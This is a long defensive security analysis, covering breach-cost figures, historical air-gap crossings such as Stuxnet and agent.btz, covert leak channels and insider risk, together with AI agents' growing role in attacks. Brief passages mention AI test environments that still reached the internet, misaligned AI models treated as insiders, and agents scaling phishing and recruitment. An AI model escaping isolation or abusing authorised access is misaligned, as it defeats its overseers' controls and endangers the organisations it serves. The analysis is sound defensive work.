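In IBM's 2026 study of 602 organisations that had suffered data breaches, a breach cost $4.56 million on average when the data was on the organisation's own premises, according to Security Management's *Threat Actors Embrace AI* (2026). The average was $5.38 million for data in a public cloud and $5.39 million for data spread across several kinds of storage.

The difference from the public cloud is about 15%, and it could arise even if on-premise storage is no safer. Breach costs vary far more between countries than between storage types, averaging $11.5 million in the United States and $3.04 million in South Africa, so a different mix of countries in each group could account for all of it. Organisations may also keep different kinds of data in each place. The sample covers only breaches of between 2,590 and 115,380 records, which leaves out the very largest.

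More importantly, every organisation in the study had been breached, so the figures measure the cost of a breach, not the chance of having one. IBM also reports that 30% of the breaches involved data held on-premise, more than any other single location, but that is hard to interpret without knowing how much data organisations keep there. Taken at face value, the 15% saving would justify moving to owned servers only if the chance of a breach rose by less than 18%. At-Bay's fourfold ratio covers only ransomware and is probably inflated by firm size, but even a much smaller increase in the chance of a breach would cancel the saving.

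### The case for owned servers

The best reason to own a server is that it removes one shared point of failure. If the State Department had run its own mail system in 2023, the key stolen from Microsoft would not have opened it. The owner can also keep full logs without paying for a higher plan, decide when to install changes, and shut the system down in an emergency without asking anyone.

But machines that organizations own also depend on outside companies. The faulty update that grounded flights in 2024 disrupted computers that airlines and hospitals ran themselves, because they all used the same security software. ConnectWise's attackers likewise reached firms through the access those firms had given this one supplier.

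Organisations depend more on outside providers for AI, because few can run the best models themselves. On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which did not return until 1 July. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) describes the episode. If the dairy had built its ordering process around an agent that used one of those models, then for 19 days, through no fault of its own or Anthropic's, it would have had to use another model, with whatever errors the change brought, or take orders by hand.

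Moving the customer database to the basement would not have helped in June, because the agent would still have called a model on somebody else's computers. Only a model on the dairy's own machines would have kept running, and it would have had to be an open-weight model, less capable than the best models. A cheaper protection is to keep a second provider ready and test the switch before it is needed. That wouldn't protect against an order that affected all American providers at once, but that risk matters more to a foreign government than to a dairy.

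Ukraine made the opposite move, under much greater pressure. Until February 2022, its law required state data to be kept on servers inside the country, many of them in government buildings. Parliament changed the law about a week before the full-scale Russian invasion, and ministries began copying their data to foreign companies' clouds in other European countries. Early in the war, a Russian missile hit a government data centre. Microsoft, which hosted some of the data, reported in June 2022 that Russia had also targeted on-premise servers in Ukraine with data-destroying software, and that spreading systems across foreign data centres had kept the government working.

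Microsoft had an interest in telling the story that way, and few organisations face missiles. Ukraine's providers were also unusually willing to help, and gave it a great deal for free. A country on worse terms with the United States could not count on that, and might have more to fear from losing the service than from a missile. But owned servers are vulnerable in peacetime too, because a fire or flood can destroy them along with any backups kept in the same building. An organisation can protect its data by keeping copies elsewhere, but if it has no second site it will probably rent the space from a cloud provider.

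### What the move does to each AI agent risk

Moving to owned servers that stay online probably raises the risk from outside agents for most organisations. Agents are good at finding the one machine that is behind on security updates, and this move makes an organisation responsible for more updates and monitoring with the same few staff. The evidence is imperfect, because nearly all of it predates the agent attacks of 2026 and firm size distorts the insurance figures. But the Exchange and SharePoint campaigns and the VPN claims all support this conclusion, which also fits the advice from CISA and Britain's NCSC to reduce the number of systems that outsiders can reach. An organisation with its own round-the-clock security team, or one that spies would target through its provider, could reasonably conclude the opposite.

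The risk from the organisation's own agents hardly changes. An agent that may read supplier emails and pay invoices has the same powers whether the accounts system is in a data centre or in the basement. O'Flaherty (2026) reports in *After recent hacks, enterprises need to gain control of their own AI* that experts think agents may already be doing things inside businesses unnoticed. Owning the server gives the dairy more complete records for spotting this, but somebody has to read them. In IBM's 2025 data, AI that a vendor delivered as a cloud service accounted for 29% of AI security incidents and vendor AI on the customer's premises for 19%, according to Security Management's *Global Data Breach Costs Drop*. We can't tell much about which is safer from these figures without knowing how many organisations use each kind.

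The only risk that clearly falls is the one from the provider, and only for the systems that move. If the dairy moves its database in-house but its agents still use a hosted model, a thief can no longer use the cloud provider's keys to read its customer records. But a breach at the AI company could still expose whatever the agents send there, and another withdrawal like the one in June would still stop the agents from working.

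## How isolated networks have been breached

An air gap should protect the dairy's pasteurising line far better than moving a server to the basement. This assumes that disconnecting a system really cuts off an attacker's network access, and that the remaining routes are harder to use or less often used. Past breaches give reasons to doubt both assumptions. Some owners thought they had an air gap when a forgotten cable or service still connected their network to others. Others had a real gap, but somebody carried the attacker's software across it.

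### Connections the owners did not know about

Sean McGurk, who ran the Department of Homeland Security's cybersecurity watch centre, told the U.S. House of Representatives on 25 May 2011 that in hundreds of assessments of private companies, his department had never found an operational technology network that was separate from the company's business network. He said the two had 11 direct connections on average, and up to 250 in extreme cases.

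The companies had asked for help, some of them after an intrusion, so they were not a random sample and their networks may have been worse than average. But this can hardly explain the whole result. If a random sample of 300 companies had included none with a separate network, the true share of such companies would very probably be below 1%. McGurk's figures are 15 years old, and a connection to the business network may have a firewall. He also didn't conclude that separation was pointless. Many of the machines were 10 to 30 years old and could not take new security software, and he wanted owners either to enclose them in a secure environment or to reduce the risk of running them connected.

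Companies have since continued to overestimate how well their networks are separated. Kim Zetter, a journalist who wrote a book on the Stuxnet attack, gave Congress two American examples in her written testimony, *Fully Operational* (Zetter, 2025). In 2020 the US government described an attack on a gas compression plant, where ransomware spread from the business network to the poorly separated control network and stopped work for two days. A year later criminals put ransomware on the business network of Colonial Pipeline, which carries 45% of the fuel used on the US East Coast. The company said its business and control networks were separate, yet it shut down the whole pipeline within about an hour because its chief executive feared the ransomware would spread to the controls. The pipeline stayed shut for nearly a week.

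The South Korean military kept its intranet separate from the internet, but in September 2016 hackers got in through a military data centre where one server was connected to both networks. The defence ministry blamed North Korea, which denied involvement. In October 2017 the lawmaker Rhee Cheol-hee said the intruders had taken 235 gigabytes of documents, including wartime plans drawn up with the United States, and that the ministry had still not identified about 80% of the material. AI developers made a similar mistake in July and August 2026, when test environments they meant to keep offline still had a path to the internet.

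None of these networks had an air gap as the CNSS defines it, so the breaches show that owners can be wrong about having a gap, not that air gaps fail. That mistake could be worse than having an ordinary connected system. For example, the maker of the dairy's pasteurising equipment might have fitted a mobile modem ten years ago so that its technicians could read error codes from home. If the dairy thinks the line is isolated, it may stop patching and monitoring it, leaving it poorly defended against an agent that finds the modem. The dairy could use its own agent to look for such connections, but it would have to keep looking, because every repair visit or new machine may add another.

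### A USB drive on a military laptop

In 2008 someone plugged an infected USB drive into a laptop at a US military base in the Middle East. The laptop was attached to the network of Central Command, which directs American forces in the region. Malicious software on the drive, known as agent.btz, spread unnoticed to unclassified and classified systems. Classified military networks have no direct connection to the internet, but the drive let the software bypass that protection.

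The Pentagon spent nearly 14 months cleaning its networks and temporarily banned USB drives. The episode led to the creation of US Cyber Command, which directs the military's operations in computer networks. It is not publicly known whether the intruders got any secrets out.

US officials blamed a foreign intelligence agency, and in 2016 the government attributed the software to Russian intelligence. Some insiders had doubted that it was a spying operation. If they were right, the case is more worrying for ordinary organisations, because the software reached an isolated network without anyone planning it. An infection that spreads on shared drives can enter such a network whenever an employee plugs in an infected drive.

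### Stuxnet at Natanz

Stuxnet is the best-documented attack across a real air gap. The software sabotaged centrifuges, the fast-spinning machines that enrich uranium, at Iran's underground plant at Natanz. Zetter dates the first infections there to late 2007. The control systems had no direct connection to the internet, so the attackers needed an insider to bring the software in. They caused gradual damage that looked like ordinary breakdowns, hoping to slow Iran's nuclear programme while diplomats negotiated. Iranian engineers knew something was wrong, but nobody discovered the cause until 2010.

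Journalists have given different accounts of the insider. In 2019 Yahoo News reported that he was a mechanic working for a front company, and its reporters believed he was Iranian. In January 2024 the Dutch newspaper de Volkskrant named him as Erik van Sabben, a Dutch engineer in Dubai who was married to an Iranian woman. Iran International's *New Revelations Shed More Light On Sabotage Of Iran Nuclear Program* says that Dutch intelligence recruited him in 2005 at the request of the American and Israeli secret services. According to *Dutch National Sabotaged Nuclear Facility in Iran* (Aksunger, 2024), de Volkskrant reported that he installed equipment containing the software at Natanz in 2007. The United States and Israel have never acknowledged the operation. The newspaper's account led to a debate in the Netherlands over how much the Dutch services had known and whether they had properly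 informed ministers. Erasmus University Rotterdam's *The Stuxnet Operation* rejects the idea that the services acted independently.

If de Volkskrant is right, the delivery came about two years after the recruitment, and equipment that the plant had reason to accept crossed the air gap. Guards who searched every visitor for USB drives would not necessarily have stopped it.

The attackers later used other organisations to reach their target. The *Stuxnet Dossier* by the security company Symantec, revised in February 2011, covers attacks between June 2009 and May 2010. Each copy of the software kept a list of the computers it had passed through, which let Symantec trace about 12,000 infections back to ten original ones at five organisations, all with a presence in Iran. On one day in May 2010, someone plugged the same infected drive into three computers at one of these organisations. Symantec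 thought the target must have worked closely with the five. It speculated that a contractor with access to the plant might have carried the software in, perhaps unknowingly.

Delivery by hand was slow. Symantec found that a median of 26 days, and a maximum of 28, passed between the attackers finishing a version and that version first infecting a computer.

#### What it damaged

International inspectors counted 8,692 installed centrifuges at Natanz in November 2009, the highest number up to then. By February 2010 Iran had removed about 1,000 of them, The Christian Science Monitor reported. The inspectors did not record why. Albright, Brannan and Walrond (2010), in *Did Stuxnet Take Out 1,000 Centrifuges at the Natanz Enrichment Plant?*, inferred that the machines had broken. They thought Stuxnet could be responsible because so many failures in a short time were unusual even for a model that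 often broke.

Their follow-up in February 2011 found that Stuxnet had helped slow Iran's nuclear programme but had not stopped the country from stockpiling enriched uranium, according to Dawn's *Stuxnet rattled Iran but atom work goes on* (2011). Another 1,000 or so centrifuges had broken in routine operation, so Stuxnet may have done about as much damage as normal wear. The loss may still have mattered more than that comparison implies, because Iran perhaps had materials for only 12,000 to 15,000 centrifuges in total. The follow-up also concluded that destroying centrifuges by computer may be harder than people commonly think, according to Iran Times, which quotes both estimates.

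The attack also took a lot of labor and expertise to prepare. Symantec guessed that developing it took five to ten core developers about six months, not counting testers and managers. Zetter adds that the attackers needed to understand the centrifuges and the uranium gas as well as the computers, and that they built a working replica of part of the plant to test the effects.

#### Where else it went

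By 29 September 2010 Symantec had counted about 100,000 computers infected with Stuxnet, roughly 60% of them in Iran, and had seen infections in more than 155 countries. It could count only machines that contacted the attackers' servers over the internet, so the total left out infected computers on isolated networks. Nobody knows the exact number, but Zetter puts it in the millions. The 12,000 infections that Symantec traced are also only a fraction, because they came from 3,280 copies of the software that it and six other companies had collected, according to Symantec's *Updated W32.Stuxnet Dossier Available*.

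The version that the attackers planted at a single organisation in March 2010 accounts for about 8,300 (69%) of the 12,000 traced infections. The attackers had given the later versions more ways to spread, probably because they couldn't control the software once it was offline. Zetter thinks this was reckless, and it is how outsiders discovered the operation.

The computers outside Natanz were not sabotaged, because the software acted only on the specific equipment it targeted, but their owners still had to clean them. Eugene Kaspersky, founder of the Russian security company Kaspersky, said that Stuxnet had also got into a Russian nuclear power plant that was not connected to the internet. If so, it crossed a second air gap that the attackers had no known reason to cross. Less careful attackers could have damaged that plant too, so Iran's air gap may have put other organisations at risk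 by pushing the attackers towards software that spread on its own.

### What attackers have built since

The Slovak security company ESET (2021) compared all the publicly known toolkits that attackers had built to get into air-gapped networks and communicate with them. It counted 17, four of which had come to light in the first half of 2020. All 17 relied on USB drives to move data across the gap, targeted Windows computers and were built for spying, although at least one could also carry out sabotage. ESET could not examine three of them, which are known only from leaked documents.

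Most of the tools let attackers work from a distance. The attackers first got into an office computer with an internet connection, often by email, and then depended on an employee using the same USB drive on that computer and on the isolated network. In rarer cases, all the evidence pointed to a collaborator on site. About half of the tools could only send information out, so attackers could not change the tools' instructions afterwards. Most of the others accepted only a few simple commands. The air gap therefore limited attackers even after they had crossed it.

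ESET's *GoldenJackal APT group, with air-gap-capable tools, targets systems in Europe* (2024) describes attacks on a South Asian embassy in Belarus from at least August 2019, and on a government organisation in an EU country between May 2022 and March 2024. GoldenJackal, which spies on governments and diplomats, built two separate toolsets for isolated systems in five years, which ESET considers unusual. ESET says that breaking into an air-gapped network takes far more resources than breaking into a connected one, and that only advanced persistent threat (APT) groups have built tools for it. These groups are well resourced, pursue chosen targets for a long time, and usually work for a government.

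An organisation that handles USB drives carefully may still be breached through a careless partner. Trend Micro, another security company, reported in 2020 on Tropic Trooper, a group trying to steal documents about defence and ships. The group knew that military networks might have strict checks, such as a quarantine computer for USB drives, so it looked for related organisations with weaker security. In one case it moved from a military hospital to the military's physically isolated network. The dairy could face a similar problem if its service technician uses the same laptop at several plants.

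Newer reports show that attackers are still developing ways into isolated networks, but they give less detail about victims. In December 2025, researchers at the security company Zscaler found a campaign by APT37, a group backed by North Korea. *APT37 Adds New Capabilities for Air-Gapped Networks* (Park, 2026), published in February, describes the group's new tools, which use removable drives to carry commands to isolated computers and stolen data back. Infosecurity Magazine's *North Korea's APT37 Expands Toolkit to Breach Air-Gapped Networks* names no victim, so the case is good evidence of what the group can do but weak evidence of how often it succeeds. The bait was a document in Arabic, which suggests that the group was targeting Arabic speakers.

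Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, traced an infection at a government body in Southeast Asia in June 2025 to what was probably a USB drive. It is unclear whether the network was isolated, but the incident suggests that infected drives still get into government offices 17 years after agent.btz.

### Leaks by sound, light and radio

Researchers have also shown that an isolated computer can leak data through its physical side effects. Mordechai Guri and colleagues at Ben-Gurion University in Israel have done so with fan noise, small changes in temperature and the blinking light of a hard drive, which a camera on a drone outside the window could read. They also got data out of a computer inside a metal enclosure designed to block radio signals, according to Schneier on Security's *Jumping Air Gaps* (2018). These methods only get data out after a breach. They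 require malicious software to be on the computer already and a receiver close enough to pick up the signal. ESET knew of alleged cases outside the laboratory, but none that had been publicly analysed and confirmed, and it advised defenders to deal with USB drives first. Nothing public since then appears to have changed this. A government protecting its most valuable secrets may still want shielding, but the dairy can ignore this risk.

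### How far to trust a short list

The known breaches suggest that air gaps make attacks much rarer. Robert Lee, who heads the industrial security company Dragos and testified alongside Zetter, said that criminals attack industrial organisations thousands of times a year, and that about a quarter of the attacks shut down operations completely. The 17 sets of tools that ESET studied appeared over about 15 years, or little more than one a year.

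However, these numbers measure different things. The same tools can be used against many victims, and far more organisations have connected networks than isolated ones. A proper comparison would use the number of breaches per network of each kind, but there is no public count of isolated networks.

The list also leaves out breaches that nobody has noticed. Security companies find new attacks largely through their products, which report suspicious activity over the internet. Products on an isolated network can't do this, and ESET says that delays discovery. Several of the 17 toolsets were in use for years before anyone exposed them. ESET connected the 2019 embassy attack to GoldenJackal only after finding the group's newer tools in 2022, and Stuxnet was discovered because it had spread too far. If researchers have found only one toolset in ten, the real total would be about 170, or 11 a year,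 which would still be few compared with thousands of criminal attacks.

Undiscovered breaches probably differ from the known ones. Attackers who work remotely leave traces on connected computers, where security companies can see them. An operation with a collaborator on site, or a cleared employee who copies documents and walks out, leaves almost no traces outside the building. So the finding that every toolset used USB drives, and that few needed someone on site, may partly reflect which attacks are easiest to discover.

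The premise that the remaining routes are harder and rarer looks sound for the dairy. Criminals who want a ransom have had no reason to spend months on one isolated pasteurising line when thousands of connected firms are easier to attack. The premise is less safe for the systems Vaughan wants to disconnect, because governments have a reason to attack power grids and water supplies, and they carried out most of the known breaches of isolated networks.

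An air gap still limits such an attacker considerably. In 2015, as Zetter recounts, hackers cut power to about a quarter of a million customers in Ukraine by sending commands to the grid's systems in real time, which they could not have done across a gap. The protection is not complete, because software that hackers used against Ukraine's grid a year later could act without live control once inside. But Stuxnet remains the only publicly confirmed case of physical sabotage across an air gap, and it took years.

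Most of the known crossings also depended on habits that an owner can change. Alexis Dorais-Joncas, a researcher at ESET, said that air-gapping gives extra protection but doesn't stop attackers from exploiting outdated systems or employees' bad habits. Organisations could have blocked much of what ESET found by issuing their own drives, checking them on a separate computer and forbidding all others. These measures would have been less effective against a recruited engineer with a legitimate delivery.

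### Whether AI makes crossing a gap cheaper

If attackers have avoided isolated networks mainly because breaching them is expensive, the protection from isolation could weaken as AI lowers the cost. The known breaches give a rough idea of which costs AI can reduce.

| Part of the work | What it took in known cases | Likely effect of AI |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Writing the tools | For Stuxnet, perhaps five to ten core developers for six months | Large saving |
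| Understanding the target | For Stuxnet, detailed knowledge of the plant and an imitation of part of it | Some saving, but the attacker still needs the documents and equipment |
| Getting into a connected computer nearby | Often a deceptive email | Large saving |
| Getting something across the gap | For Stuxnet, reportedly two years from recruitment to delivery; elsewhere, waiting for an employee to carry a drive | Little saving |
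| Learning whether it worked | Waiting for a drive to come back out | Little saving |

The last column is a judgement, because there is little direct evidence. The models that beat AISI's Zero Energy range built their own tools, which suggests that writing software is becoming a smaller obstacle. TrendAI's *2026 H1 APT Report* (2026) found that state-aligned groups used AI in more stages of their intrusions during the first half of the year, and that China-aligned groups used it to improve exploits and build malware. But there appears to be no public case of AI helping anyone get into an isolated network.

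The lack of known AI-assisted breaches is only weak reassurance so soon after these tools appeared, because breaches can take years to become public. GoldenJackal's attack on the embassy in Belarus began in 2019, and ESET reported it in 2024. With a similar delay, an AI-assisted breach of an isolated network in 2026 would become public around 2031.

AI would probably have saved little time at Natanz, where the attackers had to find the right person and place them inside. It might have replaced most of the skilled developers, so that a group without such people could attempt something similar. AI would save more effort in attacks like GoldenJackal's, where the attackers' main work was writing tools and getting into an office computer, and the victim's own staff carried the malware to the isolated machines.

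The protection an air gap still gives may therefore depend on how often people carry things across it. If the dairy's staff take production figures out on a USB drive every evening, an attacker who gets into an office computer has a daily chance to reach the line. If the only thing carried in is a software update twice a year, the attacker may wait months for one attempt, and AI does almost nothing to shorten the wait.

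## People with authorised access

Operators, a manager and the equipment maker's technician will still use the dairy's pasteurising line after the dairy removes the last network cable. Each of them can damage the line, copy its data or carry in an infected drive, and an air gap does little to prevent this. Whether the remaining routes are harder to use, or rarer, therefore depends largely on how often people with authorised access cause harm.

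Some insiders steal or sabotage on purpose, but more make mistakes. Outsiders also steal the passwords of people who have done nothing wrong and log in as them. Pistillo, Stix and colleagues (2026), in *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk*, would also count AI models with authorised access as insiders.

### What the newest figures count

Insiders were responsible for 12% of 22,345 breaches, down from 18% a year earlier, according to Verizon's *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report*. The report covers November 2024 to October 2025, before the summer's agent attacks. Its records come from almost a hundred contributors, including police forces, insurers and firms that investigate attacks. Verizon counts an event as a breach only if somebody confirmed that data reached an unauthorised person.

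Mistakes account for most of that 12%. The most common are sending data to the wrong person, leaving a database open to the internet and losing a device. Deliberate misuse makes up just under 4% of all breaches, and in 60% of those cases the motive was convenience, as when an employee emails company files to a personal account to work from home. That leaves about 1.5% of breaches that involved an insider motivated by money, espionage or a grudge.

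The figures look much larger in the Ponemon Institute's *2026 Cost of Insider Risks* (2026). Its researchers interviewed 8,750 IT and security staff at 354 organisations. The organisations averaged 13.8 incidents a year from carelessness, 6.3 from malice and 5.3 from stolen credentials. An incident cost roughly $750,000 if the insider was careless or malicious, and about $840,000 if credentials were stolen. DTEX, which sells insider-risk management software, sponsored the study.

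| Kind of insider | Verizon: share of breaches | Ponemon: yearly incidents per organisation | What an air gap changes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Deliberate | Just under 4% | 6.3 | The insider has to carry the data out of the building |
| Careless | Nearly 9% | 13.8 | Data can't go straight to a wrong address or an open web server, but staff use more drives and can lose or infect them |
| Identity stolen | Counted as an outside attack | 5.3 | The stolen password works only for somebody at the machine |

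An air gap helps a good deal with stolen logins and some mistakes, but least with insiders who mean to do harm.

### Why a share of breaches is not a risk per employee

Verizon's 12% is the share of all breaches that insiders caused. It doesn't account for the number of employees, so the dairy can't use it to estimate how likely any one of its staff is to cause a breach.

Insiders' share of breaches also rises when outsiders cause fewer of them. Suppose a group of organisations has 100 breaches a year in Verizon's proportions, 88 by outsiders and 12 by insiders. If air gaps stop 80 of the outsiders' breaches, insiders cause 12 of the remaining 20. Their share has risen from 12% to 60%, although their behaviour hasn't changed. A security manager who saw only the percentages might conclude that staff had become more dangerous.

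The same caution applies to the fall from 18% to 12%. Verizon examined more breaches than in any earlier edition, so the number that insiders caused may well have risen while their share fell. Verizon also attributes part of the recent decline in misuse to changes in who contributes data.

Differences between sectors partly reflect reporting rules. Insiders account for 44% of breaches in public administration, 5% in manufacturing and 3% in utilities, but Verizon points out that government bodies often have to report more kinds of incident than companies do. About two-fifths of the insider breaches in the data were in public administration. Without that sector, insiders would account for about 8% of breaches overall.

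The 3% figure for utilities is less reassuring than it looks for the power and water systems that Vaughan wants to disconnect, because it counts only breaches, in which data is disclosed. If an employee shut down a pump, Verizon would record an incident but not a breach. Pistillo and colleagues describe a network engineer who denied the city of San Francisco administrative control over parts of its own network. For operational technology, that sort of harm matters more than a leak.

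Ponemon's study can't be used to estimate the risk per employee either, because it included only organisations that had already had at least one serious insider event. Their headcounts also ranged from under 500 to over 75,000. The average of 6.3 malicious incidents would mean a yearly chance of 1 in 160 per employee at a firm of 1,000 people, but 1 in 1,600 at a firm of 10,000. The study's three averages add up to 25.4 incidents per organisation, whereas its total of 7,490 incidents gives 21. Ponemon's advice is less open to doubt than these totals. *Lessons Learned from the 2026 Global Cost of Insider Risks* (Ponemon, 2026) recommends that organisations deal with careless staff first, because they cause most incidents.

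### Three leaks from isolated networks

Some of the largest known leaks of secrets came from networks that outsiders could not reach over the internet.

Chelsea Manning, a US Army intelligence analyst in Iraq, leaked more than 700,000 secret military and State Department documents and was sentenced to 35 years in prison, according to MPR News' *Manning's conviction, 35-year sentence upheld* (2014). Many of the documents came from SIPRNet, the Defense Department's secret-level network, and investigators suspected that Manning had copied them to a compact disc. Manning had signed a use policy promising to protect classified information, according to the appeal opinion on FindLaw.

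A signature was one of the few limits on what an analyst could take from SIPRNet, the US Defense Department's network for secret data. Takai and Ferguson (2011), in *Joint Statement for the Record*, told the Senate that the network linked about 2,000 military locations and had 400,000 to 500,000 department users, all with secret-level clearance. A large amount of its data had little or no access control. They said the department had since stopped most machines from writing to discs and drives. About 12% kept the ability for operational reasons, under controls such as requiring two people to operate designated machines together. These measures limit what one person can carry out, which the network's isolation had not done.

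Edward Snowden had more powerful access than Manning because he administered systems for the National Security Agency (NSA) as a contractor. According to the House Permanent Select Committee on Intelligence's *Executive Summary of Review of the Unauthorized Disclosures* (2016), he took more than 1.5 million classified documents. The committee found that he misled colleagues to get their login credentials and used his administrator's rights to search their personal drives. It strongly criticises Snowden but did not interview him, and he says he has not shared the full set of documents with anyone. Every isolated network needs administrators, and an air-gapped one may need more of them because nobody can maintain it remotely.

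The NSA responded with 40 security measures, and the Department of Defense Inspector General audited seven of them in August 2016. The agency had sorted its administrators into tiers. But three years after the leak, even this highly security-conscious organisation had not effectively reduced the number of people who could repeat it, either through privileged access or through permission to move data on removable media. Auditors also saw unlocked server racks at three of the four sites they visited. FCW's *Watchdog* (2017) describes the published audit as heavily redacted, so the size of the problem is hard to judge.

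Jack Teixeira, a junior IT specialist at an Air National Guard base in Massachusetts, maintained a top-secret network. The job required access to the system, and that access also let him read intelligence he had no need to see. According to the Department of the Air Force Inspector General's *Unauthorized Disclosure of National Security Information* (2023), the FBI believed he began posting secrets on the chat platform Discord as early as February 2022. He was arrested in April 2023. On night shifts, anyone in his three-person crew could print large numbers of documents without detection, and he reportedly took papers home to photograph them.

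On four occasions, Teixeira's colleagues saw him reading, noting down or discussing intelligence he had no reason to know, and superiors twice ordered him to stop. Three people deliberately withheld details they knew they had to report to security officials, some because they feared the officials would "overreact". The Inspector General thought proper reports could have shortened the leak by several months. Technical monitoring might also have caught him.

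All three leaks came to light because the leakers passed their material to people who published it. A spy who stays quiet is much harder to find, and Pistillo and colleagues note that some insiders hid their activities for decades. These cases also involve stolen documents, which are easy to copy. Sabotaging a pasteurising line without anyone noticing takes different skills, though breaking it crudely takes very little skill.

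### How many people to admit

Suppose 400 people have access to an isolated system, and each has a 1 in 1,000 chance a year of causing a serious breach. The chance that none of them does is 0.999^400, or about 67%. That leaves about a 33% chance of at least one serious breach in any given year, however well the system is isolated.

| People with access | Yearly chance per person | Yearly chance of at least one breach |
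| --- | --- | --- |
| 40 | 1 in 1,000 | 4% |
| 400 | 1 in 1,000 | 33% |
| 400 | 1 in 10,000 | 4% |
| 5,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 99% |
| 400,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 | 33% |

Cutting access from 400 people to 40 reduces the risk of a breach about as much as making each of the 400 ten times less likely to cause one. It is also easier to verify, because an organisation can count the people it admits more reliably than it can judge their honesty. On a network as large as SIPRNet, each user's chance of causing a breach would have to be one in a million to match the risk at the 400-person site.

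These probabilities are invented, and 1 in 1,000 is probably far too high for a leak on Manning's scale. SIPRNet dates from the mid-1990s. If it averaged 200,000 users over its first 15 years, and Manning's was the only leak of that size, the rate was about one in 3 million per user per year. But that counts only known, enormous leaks, and a much smaller one could ruin a company.

The sum also assumes that people act independently, but a round of redundancies can give many employees a grievance at once, and a hostile government can approach several people at the same site. Two-person control lowers the risk. If the 400 work in 200 fixed pairs, and a breach needs both members of a pair, the yearly chance falls from 33% to about 0.02%, provided that each person decides independently. In practice one may persuade or trick the other, as Snowden did when he obtained his colleagues' credentials.

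Suppose each person who can reach the dairy's controllers has a 1 in 1,000 chance of misusing that access in a given year. If all 200 employees can walk up to the controllers, the yearly chance that at least one of them does so is 18%. If a locked door limits access to 12 people, including the technician, the chance is 1.2%. The lock may be worth as much as the air gap, and it costs less.

Limiting access hinders organisations whose staff, unlike the dairy's operators, need large amounts of shared information. Takai and Ferguson said that agencies had opened up their networks after the attacks of 11 September 2001 exposed gaps in sharing, and that some analysts would still need enormous amounts of data.

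### Outsiders who recruit, deceive or impersonate

AI gives an outsider cheaper ways to win over or fool people with access. The evidence that this already causes more breaches is mixed.

Verizon worked with Anthropic to study 793 people or groups that had misused Anthropic's Claude models for hacking between March 2025 and February 2026. Of the help they sought with getting into a victim's systems, 44% concerned phishing and 32% concerned exploiting flaws. Yet phishing began 16% of breaches in Verizon's latest data, the same as a year earlier. Verizon suggests that AI may help weak writers produce competent phishing messages without making those messages more successful than competent phishing already was. The number of breaches that began with phishing could also have risen if the total number of breaches grew. IBM's *Cost of a Data Breach Report 2026* found that AI-driven attacks rose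 by 56%, with deepfake impersonation, meaning faked voices or video of real people, among the leading types.

In simulated attacks that employers ran on their own staff, the typical success rate was 40% higher by phone call and text message than by email. An employee with access to an isolated system still has a phone, and a caller who sounds exactly like the maintenance manager could ask them to move a file across on a drive.

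Some outsiders apply for jobs instead. North Korean IT workers have used stolen identities to get remote jobs at companies in many industries, while local accomplices keep the company laptops so that the workers appear to be in the right country. Some employers found that these impostors were among their best new recruits. Verizon estimates that the workers used about 15,000 stolen identities, at three to five per worker. That suggests a few thousand workers, though Verizon stresses how uncertain this is. Most of the activity uncovered was meant to raise money through salaries, and Verizon could not substantiate suggestions that the workers give state hackers access.

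AI can help an applicant write a convincing CV or do the daily work, but it can't replace the accomplice who has the laptops. A remote worker also can't reach an air-gapped system, because only people in the building can use it. The dairy is more exposed through its equipment maker, where a fake employee could write software that a genuine technician later installs by hand.

Spies also cultivate genuine employees. About a quarter of the espionage incidents in Verizon's data involved social engineering, or manipulating people, often by building trust over a long period. Some spies offer a target's employee a job and use the recruitment process to extract inside information.

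People with access could also be blackmailed. NetClean, which sells software that detects illegal or abusive material on work computers, found that about 1 in 500 employees across almost 270,000 machines had opened highly compromising material. At that rate, a site with 400 staff has about a 55% chance of employing at least one such person. Very few of them will ever be approached by a blackmailer, but Verizon thinks that new technology and the amount of personal information available have made it much easier to get leverage over people.

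### Whether isolation makes staff a target

Isolating a network may lead a determined attacker to go through the staff instead, as reportedly happened at Natanz. Verizon's data can't show whether isolation generally has this effect, because it doesn't record which victims had isolated networks.

The 1,000 invented dairies suffered eight network break-ins a year and two through insiders or carried devices. If air gaps stopped all eight network break-ins and every break-in did equal harm, those through insiders or carried devices would have to rise fivefold, from two to ten a year, to cancel the benefit.

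Carrying out insider attacks does not scale, which is the usual reply to worries about them. An agent can try to break into 300 organisations in a night, whereas a recruited employee works at one, needs months of persuasion and risks decades in prison. But an agent could make the first approach at scale, writing to every employee of 300 organisations in their own languages and keeping up the conversations for months.

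The more people an attacker approaches, the more likely it is that someone will report it. Suppose 1 in 1,000 would agree to help and 1 in 10 would alert security. An attacker who approached 20 people would have a 2% chance of finding someone willing and an 88% chance of being reported. Approaching all 400 would raise the chance of finding someone willing to 33%, but a report would be practically certain. If only 1 in 100 would report an approach, which may be more realistic where staff fear that security will overreact, an attacker could approach 20 people with an 82% chance that nobody reported it. Deceived employees are a harder problem, since they don't know there is anything to report.

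The premise that the remaining routes are harder and rarer therefore also holds for routes through people at most ordinary organisations, provided that few people have access. It is weaker for a power grid, because a hostile government needs to recruit only one person. The grid operator should expect more attempts to recruit its staff after it disconnects, and should spend on vetting, two-person control and easy reporting at the same time as it removes the cables.

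## Patching and monitoring without a connection

An air gap keeps out attackers, but it also cuts off software patches and monitoring by outside specialists. It reduces risk only if it lowers the threat by more than it weakens the organisation's defences. That depends mostly on how late patches arrive and how much an attacker can do in the meantime.

### How an update crosses the gap

The dairy's office computers install software updates automatically overnight, but if the pasteurising line is isolated, people have to bring each update in by hand.

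1. An employee downloads the update on a computer that has an internet connection.
2. The employee checks the maker's digital signature, which shows that the file came from the maker and that nobody has altered it since.
3. A separate machine scans the file for malicious software.
4. The employee copies the file to a clean drive and carries it to the line.
5. An engineer tries the update on a spare controller to see whether anything breaks.
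6. The dairy stops the line.
7. The engineer installs the update, restarts the line and checks that it still heats the milk correctly.

Operators test updates before installing them because a bad update can do as much damage as an attack. A faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike grounded flights in 2024 and affected nearly eight million Windows devices, according to TXOne's *OT Patch Management Playbook* (2024). NIST's *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (2023) treats repairs to operational technology as a trade-off between security, uptime and safety. Many plants have to schedule a stoppage for updates days or weeks ahead.

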